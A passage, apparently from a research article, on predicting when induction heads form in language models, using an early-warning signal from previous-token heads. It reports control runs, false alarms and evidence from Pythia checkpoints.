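Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because he had removed the repeated passages or because the models had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs. He then designed a language in which the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction could not form. A feature that an ability needs can therefore appear without the ability following. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms.

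Evidence from larger models is limited. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head had formed by about 1.1 billion tokens, but the models could not copy repeated sequences (induction) until the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. In four of the five series, the alarm based on the previous-token head came earlier than the one based on the best loss threshold. But all five learned induction at the same checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether the alarm predicts differences in timing between runs. Howe's method also requires knowing which part of the model forms first, which nobody has worked out for most abilities of large language models.
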